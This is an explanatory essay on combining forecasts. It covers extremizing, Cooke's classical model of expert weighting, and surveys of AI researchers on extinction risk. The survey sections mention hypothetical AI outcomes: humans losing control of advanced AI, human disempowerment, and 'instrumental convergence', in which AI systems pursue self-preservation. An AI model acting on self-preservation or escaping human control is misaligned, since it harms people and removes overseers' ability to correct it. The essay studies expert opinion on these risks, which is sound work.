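The 92% is higher than the 84% above because the two calculations make different assumptions about separate evidence. The 84% comes from multiplying odds, which treats each person's evidence as an unreliable sign of the outcome. The 92% comes from a model in which each person has seen some of the facts that decide the outcome, and together they have seen 60% of them.

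Under this formula, the number of specialists who agree matters much less in a large group than how differently they came to their views. As N grows, k approaches 1/λ, so if any two specialists share 80% of their evidence, a thousand of them are worth only about 1.25 forecasters with separate evidence. If each of them sees 30% of the facts, the model moves an average of 70% only to about 76%.

The model was tested on forecasts from 44 superforecasters on 123 questions, with δ and λ estimated for each question from the forecasts alone. This is possible because better-informed people tend to give more extreme forecasts, and people with the same information tend to give similar ones. The method beat the mean of the probabilities and the mean of the log odds.

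But the authors also report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing. Its members are well informed and share what they know, so each person's forecast already reflects most of the evidence. In the project's data, forecasters who rated their own expertise more highly also seemed to need less extremizing. Both findings are reasons not to apply an extremizing factor fitted to isolated volunteers to a panel of specialists who talk to one another.

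In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tested a method that estimates how much of a group's disagreement comes from private evidence and extremizes accordingly. It did best overall, but it did worse than an average of probits for groups made up almost entirely of teammates. The teammates had already shared their evidence, so their remaining disagreement was mostly random error, and the method counted some of it as private evidence.

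They also found that the method gained more from combining scattered evidence shortly before an event than 60 days ahead. They attribute this to forecasters having little separate information until news about the event starts to come out. If they are right, the argument from private evidence should be weaker still for questions about the distant future.

### When the average should move inwards

Shared evidence can reduce the extremizing factor below 1. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) shows that the right answer is sometimes less extreme than the average, and calls the adjustment "anti-extremizing".

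In one of their examples, two analysts begin with no idea how often a type of loan defaults, so they treat every default rate as equally likely and give the next loan a 50% chance of default. An analyst who then sees n loans, s of which default, should forecast (s + 1)/(n + 2) for the next one. The first analyst sees two loans, and both default, so she forecasts 75%. The second sees one default and one repayment and forecasts 50%. Their average is 62.5%.

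If the two analysts looked at four different loans, three of the four defaulted and the pooled forecast should be 67%, which is further from 50% than the average is. If they both looked at one of the loans, that loan must have defaulted, because the first analyst saw only defaults. Together they then saw three loans, two of which defaulted, so the pooled forecast should be 60%. The average is too high in this case because it counts the shared default twice.

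Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted a more flexible version of this approach to about a million home loans and 73,000 used cars. It moved the average outwards in about 80% of cases and inwards in the rest, and was slightly more accurate than the other pooling methods they tried. The forecasts came from three statistical models trained on the same data, so the 80% figure doesn't show how often a human panel's average needs extremizing.

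### Choosing the starting point

The basic formula moves every forecast away from 50%. That is right only if forecasters would say 50% before seeing any evidence of their own. If they would start from some other probability, the formula becomes

extremized log odds = starting log odds + a × (average log odds − starting log odds)

The right combined forecast can depend heavily on the probability forecasters started from. Suppose two people with independent evidence each say 70%. If they both started at 50%, their combined forecast should be 84%. If they both started at 90%, each has found evidence against the event, and their combined forecast should be 38%.

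As with the extinction forecasts discussed earlier, the starting point also decides whether extremizing raises or lowers a small probability. Suppose the average forecast of a coup is 2% and the factor is 1.5:

| Starting point | Extremized forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 4% |

Someone who pushes a small probability further from 50% out of habit assumes that the forecasters found evidence against the event, when they may have found evidence for it.

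Moving averages away from 50% worked well in the tournaments partly because most groups of forecasters overestimated the chance of change. When the researchers reworded each question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, the answer was "yes" only about one time in five. Moving an average away from 50% therefore usually lowered the probability of change, which corrected the overestimate in addition to combining evidence. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* found that, for forecasts made well before the event, correcting the overestimate contributed more than combining evidence did. A group that does not overestimate change would gain less from the same adjustment.

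### A rule for choosing the factor

Fitting the factor to past questions works only if future forecasters and questions resemble past ones. The fitted factor can also reflect chance features of the data, especially with only a few dozen questions. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden (2021) derived a factor from theory instead. They imagine an adversary who chooses what each forecaster knows so that the pooling rule does as badly as possible. They judge the rule against the squared error of someone who has everyone's evidence.

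Their guarantee requires, roughly, that each extra forecaster adds less information as the group grows. Under that condition, multiplying a large group's average distance from the shared starting point by about 1.73 gives the best worst-case result of any rule of this form. The condition fails when pieces of evidence are useful only in combination, such as two halves of a code.

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Jaime Sevilla, 2021) proposed using this factor by default and tested it on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The table gives Brier scores, and every row weights recent forecasts more heavily.

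| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Mean of log odds | 0.116 |
| Mean of log odds, extremized from 50% by 1.55 | 0.111 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, from 50% | 0.111 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, from 36% | 0.106 |

The theoretical factor wasn't tuned to these questions, yet it did as well as 1.55, which Sevilla had chosen to fit them. Using 36% as the starting point improved the score by as much again. But 36% is the share of these questions that resolved "yes", which nobody knew when making the forecasts. Sevilla acknowledges this but says the share seems to have been fairly stable over time.

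Weighting recent forecasts more heavily helped more than either change. Without it, the mean of log odds scored 0.130 rather than 0.116. Metaculus users can see each other's forecasts, so they should have less private evidence to combine. Extremizing helped anyway, which may mean that this crowd was underconfident for some other reason.

Neyman objected to a draft of Sevilla's post because the theorem is about estimates of quantities, and Sevilla applied it to log odds without a proof that it carries over. Neyman also found the meaning of the starting point unclear for many questions, and he thinks the extremizing factor should ultimately come from data. In a comment on the post, one of the theorem's authors adds that forecasters whose estimates are close together probably share more evidence, so one should extremize their average less.

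Another comment suggests that when no base rate exists, the starting point can come from well-calibrated people who know little about the subject and do hardly any research. The specialists' average is then extremized away from theirs. If the generalists said 1% and the specialists averaged 3%, a factor of 1.5 would give about 5%, higher than either group's figure.

This method gives specialists a stronger role than the others do, and it depends on the generalists knowing nothing that the specialists don't. But superforecasters who have spent weeks on a question have their own evidence and arguments, and treating their forecast as only a starting point would discard them.

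### What made superforecasters more accurate

Extremizing combines what forecasters know, but knowledge may not have been the main reason the best forecasters did better. *Bias, Information, Noise* divides forecasting error into the three parts in its title. In the example of the coin tossed twice, someone who has seen the first toss has information. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased, because her forecasts of two heads are too high on average. Someone who wrongly takes into account a toss of an unrelated coin is noisy, because her forecasts vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the outcome.

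The researchers estimated all three from forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. Superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for untrained people working alone. In the table, an information score of 1 would mean knowing everything relevant, and 0 is ideal for bias and noise. The last column shows how much each difference reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of the untrained group's score under the model.

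| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 8.1% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 23.5% |

The reductions add up to 46.6%, with half coming from less noise, about a third from less bias and about a sixth from more information. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of selection, since superforecasters also worked in teams. But less noise still accounted for half of their advantage over ordinary teams whose members had training.

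The researchers had expected otherwise. They designed the training to reduce bias, and earlier accounts described superforecasters as people who spot subtle clues that others miss. The results suggest that superforecasters owe their accuracy more to consistency than to unusual insight into the news. The researchers acknowledge that a statistical model can treat a pattern it doesn't include as noise, though tests on simulated data recovered the true values reasonably well.

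"Noise" here also covers much of what people usually call overconfidence. Someone who treats irrelevant evidence as relevant makes forecasts too far from the base rate. This makes the model useful for thinking about specialists who know more than generalists but react too strongly to what they read.

Suppose generalists have information of 0.4 and noise of 0.2, while specialists have information of 0.5 and noise of 1. Neither group is biased and the base rate is 50%. The first column below shows the expected Brier scores from the paper's formula. The second shows the expected scores after averaging the probits of a very large group whose members share the same information but make independent errors.

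| | One forecaster | Average of a large group |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Specialists | 0.27 | 0.17 |

A single specialist does worse than a single generalist, and even worse than someone who always says 50% and scores 0.25. But the specialists' average beats the generalists', because averaging removes the noise and keeps the knowledge. So a poor record for individual specialists doesn't show that a panel of them deserves little weight, unless they all make the same errors, as hedgehogs who share one big idea would.

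In the last ten days or so before a question resolved, superforecasters pushed their forecasts too close to zero. The paper suggests that they did this because they were competing for first place. If an event has a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0.5% will get a slightly better Brier score 95% of the time and a much worse one otherwise. Her expected score is worse (0.0495 rather than 0.0475, where lower is better), but over a limited number of questions the exaggeration may put her at the top of the leaderboard. A good tournament record is therefore weaker evidence that someone can tell a 0.5% risk from a 5% one than that they are accurate in general.

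## Expert panels weighted by test questions

Tournament organisers can score the same forecasters on hundreds of questions over several years, but a government that needs advice about a volcano usually has a handful of specialists and a day or two of their time. In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for such panels that he calls the classical model. Experts answer test questions from their own field as well as the questions the government cares about, and each expert's weight depends on their test answers. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists uses that include nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the long eruption on the island of Montserrat.

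### How the weights work

Each question has a numerical answer, for which an expert gives three values. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers to 20 questions should fall into these intervals about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, respectively.

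Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formulas. For N test questions, let pᵢ be the expected share of true answers in interval i and sᵢ the actual share. The mismatch between them is

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large, calculated from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 0 means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

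The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. For each question, the analyst takes the span that covers every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If rᵢ is the share of this span that interval i covers, the expert's information on that question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ). The score is the average over all questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score, but it is zero if her calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the pooled forecast the best combined score. In practice, calibration affects the weights far more than information does, because it varies so much between experts. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that across 33 panels, the best expert's calibration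 score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

### A panel of three

*The calibration score of the DM (2)*, a page from a TU Delft online course, describes a fictional panel that answers five questions about intelligence in primary school children. The true answer to one question is 47. Expert A gives 2, 5 and 8, Expert B gives 20, 35 and 45, and Expert C gives 42, 44 and 46, so all three ranges are too low. The table shows how many of the five true answers fell in each of an expert's four intervals, and the resulting scores.

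| Expert | True answers per interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 0, 2 | 0.00004 | 1.418 | 0.00007 |
| B | 0, 2, 2, 1 | 0.608 | 0.558 | 0.434 |
| C | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 0.327 | 1.354 | 0.566 |

For Expert B, the mismatch is 10 × (0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05)), or 1.83. A perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large 60.8% of the time. Multiplying each expert's probability by their information score gives 0.339 for B and 0.443 for C. Each expert's weight is this product divided by the panel's total of 0.782.

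Expert C's ranges missed two true answers and B's missed only one, but C gets more weight because her ranges are much narrower. Expert A's ranges are also narrow, but they missed every true answer, so A's weight is tiny. Any calibration cut-off between A's score and C's would reduce A's weight to zero, and a cut-off just above C's score would give B all the weight.

The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights. On the question whose answer is 47, the weighted panel gives a median of 42.8 and a 90% range of 21 to 46. With equal weights, the median is 34.3 and the range is 3 to 46. The weighted median is closer to the truth on all five questions, but those same questions determined the weights.

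Scores from so few questions also depend on details that have little to do with skill. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe two experts who give identical ranges on ten questions, but one gets four medians exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 for calibration and the other 0.83, because the method counts a true answer equal to the median as falling in the lower half. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences of this size.

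### Results from real panels

Colson and Cooke scored 33 real panels on the same questions used to set the experts' weights, and performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes an earlier comparison of this kind for reusing the test questions and for judging the results by the same formula that produced the weights.

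Robert Clemen had raised the first of these problems in 2008. The correct answers to a panel's main questions seldom become known, so he left out one test question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and scored the pooled forecast on the question he had left out. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily happen by chance.

Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts predicted the tosses equally well, so they get equal weight, and the pooled forecast is 50%. If Clemen holds back a tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. A held-back head also gets only 32%, so the weighted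 forecast looks bad on every toss.

Those lopsided weights would do only slightly worse than equal ones on new tosses, giving the actual result a geometric mean probability of about 47% instead of 50%. The reply therefore shows that Clemen's test exaggerates how much performance weights reduce accuracy. They still reduce it slightly in this example, because the experts are equally good and only chance makes their weights unequal.

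Later researchers held back more questions at once. Eggstaff and colleagues split each panel's questions in every possible way, using one part to set the weights and the rest to test them. Colson and Cooke preferred to set the weights with 80% of the questions. Cooke and colleagues later extended that analysis to 49 panels with 530 experts.

| Comparison | Panels | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|
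| Clemen | 14 | 9 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 42 |

The panels in these rows overlap, but the overall result is unlikely to be luck. Cooke co-wrote the last two comparisons, and one of Eggstaff's co-authors also worked on the last one.

"Ahead" means a higher product of calibration and information, and performance weights are ahead because of information. In the 49 panels, their average calibration score on the held-back questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but their ranges were narrower by enough to make up for this. A government that worries mainly about overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights. On a simpler measure, though, Eggstaff and colleagues found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. These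 predictions reuse the same few hundred questions, so the 74% figure is much less certain than it would be if they were independent.

Performance weights also had a much smaller advantage over equal weights on held-back questions than on the questions used to set them. Across the 33 panels, their combined score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weights on the original questions but only 1.4 times on held-back ones. Individual panels varied widely, with a ratio of 7.5 for one on flight crew errors and 0.44 for one on the effectiveness of surgery.

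Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in skill by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If the experts differed only by luck, the shuffled panels should look like the real ones. But the real panels had better top experts and bigger differences between members than luck could plausibly explain.

Asking experts for ranges may help more than weighting the experts by performance. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the correct answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but pooling their full distributions and taking the median gave a number close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the panels, averaging medians produced errors 1.46 times as large as pooling distributions equally, and 1.65 times as large as pooling them with performance weights.

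Weights can't help much if nobody on the panel is accurate. In *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, Colson, Megiddo and colleagues (2019) ran panels in four European countries with ten test questions each. In France and Italy, one expert on each panel received all the weight, as happens in about a third of applications. In Spain, no expert reached a calibration score of 0.05, and both performance weights and equal weights did badly. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in older panels also scored below 0.05 on questions from their own fields.

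### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Suppose two forecasters estimate a quantity, and their errors are independent, average zero and have variances of 1 and 1.5. If the better forecaster gets weight w, the error of the weighted average has a variance of

w² + 1.5(1 − w)² = 0.60 + 2.5(w − 0.6)²

The ideal weights are 0.6 for the better forecaster and 0.4 for the other, which give a variance of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4% more. A weight below 0.5 or above 0.7 for the better forecaster gives a higher variance than equal weights.

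An analyst has to estimate the weights from test questions. If the estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation above 0.1, equal weights do better overall. With normally distributed errors, reaching that precision takes a little over 20 test questions, but many panels answer only about ten.

The case for weighting is stronger when forecasters differ more in skill or tend to make the same errors. In every row below, using the better forecaster alone gives a variance of 1.

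| Error variances | Correlation | Ideal weights | Variance with ideal weights | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.5 | 0 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| 1 and 9 | 0 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.96, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

In the second row, averaging is much worse than ignoring the weaker forecaster. With independent errors, this happens whenever one variance is more than three times the other. In the third row, the forecasters mostly make the same mistakes, so averaging cancels little of their error. In both rows, any weights that favour the better forecaster beat equal weights, so the analyst only needs to know which forecaster is better.

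*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found a similar pattern in panels of language models. Equal weights were competitive when all the models were strong, but fragile when the panel included unreliable ones.

Small differences in skill take many questions to detect. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

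Adding similar questions may not help either. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that test questions often cover the same indicator in several regions or years, so one surprise can make an expert wrong on many at once. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, the questions carry no more information than about 15 independent ones, however many there are.

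### Between one expert and everyone

For the select crowds described earlier, Mannes, Soll and Larrick propose a simple average of roughly the top five people. This avoids estimating exact weights and still gets most of the benefit of averaging. Suppose each person's error has a variance of 1, and half of that comes from mistakes everyone shares. Averaging five people reduces the variance to 0.6, while averaging fifty reduces it only to 0.51. Leaving out the other 45 people therefore raises the variance only slightly, and it improves the average if they are much less accurate than the five.

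Budescu and Chen's method, which did well on the 1,233 judges described earlier, measures how much worse the crowd would do without each person. This can favour people with poor individual scores. Suppose two events both happen. Two forecasters each gave them probabilities of 90% and 30%, and a third gave 20% and 90%. The third has the worst Brier score, 0.325 compared with 0.25. But the average of all three forecasts scores 0.181, and without the third person it would score 0.25. Dropping one of the other two would make almost no difference, because they gave the same forecasts. The method could therefore give weight to a specialist with unusual evidence even if her own record was mediocre.

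Both methods need questions with known answers. Another approach instead asks people to predict what everyone else will say. Chen and colleagues trace it to Prelec's work from 2004 onwards, including the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that proves more popular than the group predicted.

Suppose 100 people say whether Australia's capital is Sydney or Canberra. The 65 who say Sydney expect 80% of the group to agree with them. The 35 who say Canberra know that Sydney is a common mistake and expect 70% to choose it. The average prediction is that 23.5% will say Canberra, but 35% do, so the rule correctly picks Canberra.

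This rule is attractive for AI risk because it can be applied without waiting for the outcome. But it can pick a false belief that outsiders think is rarer than it is. If most people underestimate how many AI researchers worry about extinction, the worry will look surprisingly popular whether or not it is justified.

### Weighting by stated confidence

Weighting answers by how sure people are doesn't require known answers either, but it tends to strengthen popular mistakes. If the people who say Sydney are 80% confident and those who say Canberra are 70% confident, this weighting raises Sydney's share from 65% to 68%. Koriat's experiments with pairs, described earlier, found the same problem on questions that most people got wrong.

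Users of the classical model generally avoid self-ratings. In *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) explain that they asked experts in their ice-sheet study to assess themselves but did not use the answers as weights. One version of the model lets experts adjust their own influence by giving more weight to those with narrower ranges on a particular question. Hanea and Nane compared this version with the standard one in 74 studies, scoring both on the questions that set the weights. The pooled forecast was more informative in 57% of the studies but better calibrated in only 21%.

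### When one expert is enough

If a well-calibrated expert knows everything the others know and more, averaging her forecast with theirs can only make it less accurate in expectation. In the earlier coup example, the army specialist also knew what the news reader knew, and averaging their forecasts would worsen her expected Brier score from 0.0495 to 0.054.

Chen and colleagues calculate how much accuracy an aggregator loses by not knowing which of two experts is better informed. With the best pooling rule, the expected squared error is at most about 0.0225 higher than the ideal. That is small for an event with a probability near 50%, but large compared with the difference between the squared errors of a 3% and a 0.38% forecast.

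Relying on one person can also protect against mistakes that a majority shares. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Arieli and colleagues on combining yes-or-no recommendations from a large group. Under several standard measures of worst-case performance, the best rule is to follow one person picked at random.

A majority can be right less often than its members. Suppose every member of a group is right about 60% of the time. If the whole group is right on 20% of questions and just under half of it is right on the other 80%, the majority is right only 20% of the time. This is an extreme case. If the members' errors were independent, the majority of a large group would almost always be right.

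Tang and Zhang (2026) show in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* how to keep everything a chosen specialist knows while adding what others know. Suppose patients come in three equally common types. One doctor can't tell the first two types apart, and gives both a 30% chance of having a disease and the third type 70%. Another doctor gives the first type 10% but can't tell the second and third apart, and gives both 60%. If both doctors are well calibrated, the second type must have a 50% chance, because the first two types average 30% and the first has 10%.

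The resulting forecasts of 10%, 50% and 70% have an expected Brier score of 0.183. The doctors score 0.21 and 0.19 on their own, and the simple average of their forecasts scores 0.188. But this method requires calibrated experts and a record of what each one says about each type of case, and nobody has either for forecasts of human extinction from AI.

### What AI risk would require

The classical model depends on the assumption that people who do well on the test questions will also do well on the question that matters. Hanea and Nane say the best test questions ask about future events in the same subject, and questions about past facts in a neighbouring subject are the last resort. No data existed for a study of how a parasite affects one species of oyster, so the organisers used test questions about the same parasite in another species and a related parasite in the same species.

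For AI risk, the closest equivalents would be questions about AI capabilities, investment, accidents and regulation. Many of the answers would depend on how fast AI improves, so a long list of these questions might measure an expert's accuracy no better than a few independent ones. The questions would also test knowledge of AI's progress better than judgment about whether people could control a much more capable system.

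Hanea and Nane recommend asking test questions in the same format as the real ones, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. The classical model normally uses experts' ranges for quantities, but extinction is a yes-or-no event. Cooke proposed a version for events, but it has rarely been used and needs many more test questions.

An organiser could use test scores only for the part of the problem they are relevant to. Suppose, for illustration, that specialists give a 75% chance that AI much more capable than people will arrive by 2100, and a 4% chance that it would then cause extinction, for an overall risk of 3%. Generalists give 38% and 1%, for an overall risk of 0.38%. If the specialists did much better on test questions about AI progress, the organiser might adopt their 75%, but combining it with the generalists' 1% would raise the overall risk only to 0.75%.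 Moving closer to 3% would require evidence about which group better judges the chance that such AI would cause extinction. The test questions would have to cover rare, harmful outcomes of new technologies to provide that evidence, because skill at forecasting AI progress over the next few years has not yet been shown to predict skill at forecasting those outcomes.

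## Surveys of AI researchers on extinction risk

Few AI specialists have been scored on the kind of test questions used in Cooke's method, so most of what governments know about their views comes from surveys. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known surveys, which ask researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals how fast AI will improve and how harmful it could be.

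In October 2023 the group emailed 20,066 people who had published at six of these venues in 2022, and offered them $50 each. It received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate among working addresses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2025).

### What the researchers answered

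For one question, all respondents were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each person also got one of three extinction questions at random. The basic version asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and the third added a 100-year limit to the basic version. The medians and means below are from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

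| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Of the AI researchers surveyed, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that 68% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

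Some of the answers are inconsistent. The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was twice as high as for extinction from AI in general, but it can't be more likely because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a particular route to disaster may have made disaster seem more likely, as it did when Tetlock asked his experts about the breakup of Canada.

The mean answer was lower for the general question (9%) than for the basic extinction question (16.2%), even though the general question assumed very capable AI and covered other terrible outcomes as well as extinction. Some respondents may have counted disempowerment as only "on balance bad", which got a mean of 18%. Respondents may also give different numbers when they divide 100% among five outcomes than when they answer a single question.

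AI Impacts acknowledges in its methods *FAQ* that the answers don't show how much of the risk is literal extinction, and that the share may be low. So the 5% median isn't comparable with the 3% chance that experts in the 2022 tournament gave of AI reducing the population below 5,000 by 2100. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a much lower threshold for catastrophe, under which a financial loss of $100 billion was enough. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

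AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said in its October 2025 FAQ that the results would be out soon, but it had not posted them on its blog by May 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models the basic extinction question and still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

Opinion may have shifted since 2023, when 35% of surveyed AI researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys' questions differ too much for us to measure the change by comparing the results.

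### Whether worried people were more likely to respond

About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but only 15% of the people contacted responded. The share among everyone contacted could in principle be as low as 9%, if none of the nonrespondents agreed.

The bias was probably much smaller than that. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues also compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents. People with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person, and women 66% as likely, but neither difference could have changed the overall results much.

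The best evidence on selection bias comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part because of a long-standing worry about AI, and AI Impacts reports that their median answer to the extinction questions was also 5%.

People unused to small probabilities may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In one experiment, college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events. AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair defence of the median, but it doesn't show that people who write 5% could tell a 5% risk from a 1% risk.

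### Whether thought raises estimates

On the extinction questions, researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. In log odds, this gap is about 30% as large as the gap between experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. On the general question, both groups gave a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome.

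Another table in the paper suggests a much larger effect, but its figures are hard to reconcile with the results for the whole sample. It reports that 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little about it. Together, those two groups would contain about 1,001 such people. Only 38% of the whole sample, or about 1,028 people, gave 10% or more. That leaves about 27 of the roughly 970 people who had given the subject moderate thought, or 3%, when one would expect a share between 34% and 71%.

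The same table conflicts with the paper's medians for an extremely good outcome. In the table, 68% of those who had thought little gave such an outcome more than a 10% chance, but their median is 10%, so no more than half can have done so. Among those who had thought more, the table puts the share above 10% at 41%, but their median is 15%, so it must be at least half. Unless the two tables group people differently, at least one of them is wrong. Someone could settle this with the public survey data, but until then the 71% figure is not good evidence that thinking more raises concern.

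Seniority made little difference. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 59% among those with over 1,000 citations, 56% among those with over 10,000, and 48% among those who had spent at least 20 years in their field. Long experience of AI research does not seem to make people more worried, and may make them slightly less so.

### Familiarity with safety research

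How much someone has thought about a subject is a crude measure of what they know. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew particular ideas from AI safety research. About 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed responded. Two-thirds of the sample were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

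Many experts in machine learning knew little about safety research. For example, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as self-preservation, or had only heard of it. Only 21% knew the concept at least fairly well, a figure the paper's abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it. Safety researchers knew somewhat less about machine learning concepts than the other experts did.

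Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more concerned. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation of −0.23 between familiarity and agreement that the risks are overstated accounts for only about 5% of the variation in views, and the few safety researchers in the sample could have produced most of that correlation. They averaged 1.57 on the five-point agreement scale, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity, which ran from 0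 to 4 and had a standard deviation of 1.3, the correlation would be about −0.19 even if familiarity made no difference to views within either group.

Knowing the vocabulary also partly reflects whose work people have read. One term, "coherent extrapolated volition", comes from a 2004 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Someone who knows the term well has probably read a lot by people who share his worries.

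Field also ran an experiment that could have shown whether learning the arguments changes minds. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three warned about the dangers of technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The reading also took only five minutes, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of years of study.

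### Safety leaders and self-selection

People who work on catastrophic risk give far higher numbers than most AI researchers. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in the field surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5%, the same as the median in the 2023 survey, to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the answers also include the risk from other causes. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

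The organisers acknowledged that this was a self-selected group. A critic added that the organisers had chosen guests partly for a shared outlook and had sent them memos arguing for particular priorities. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

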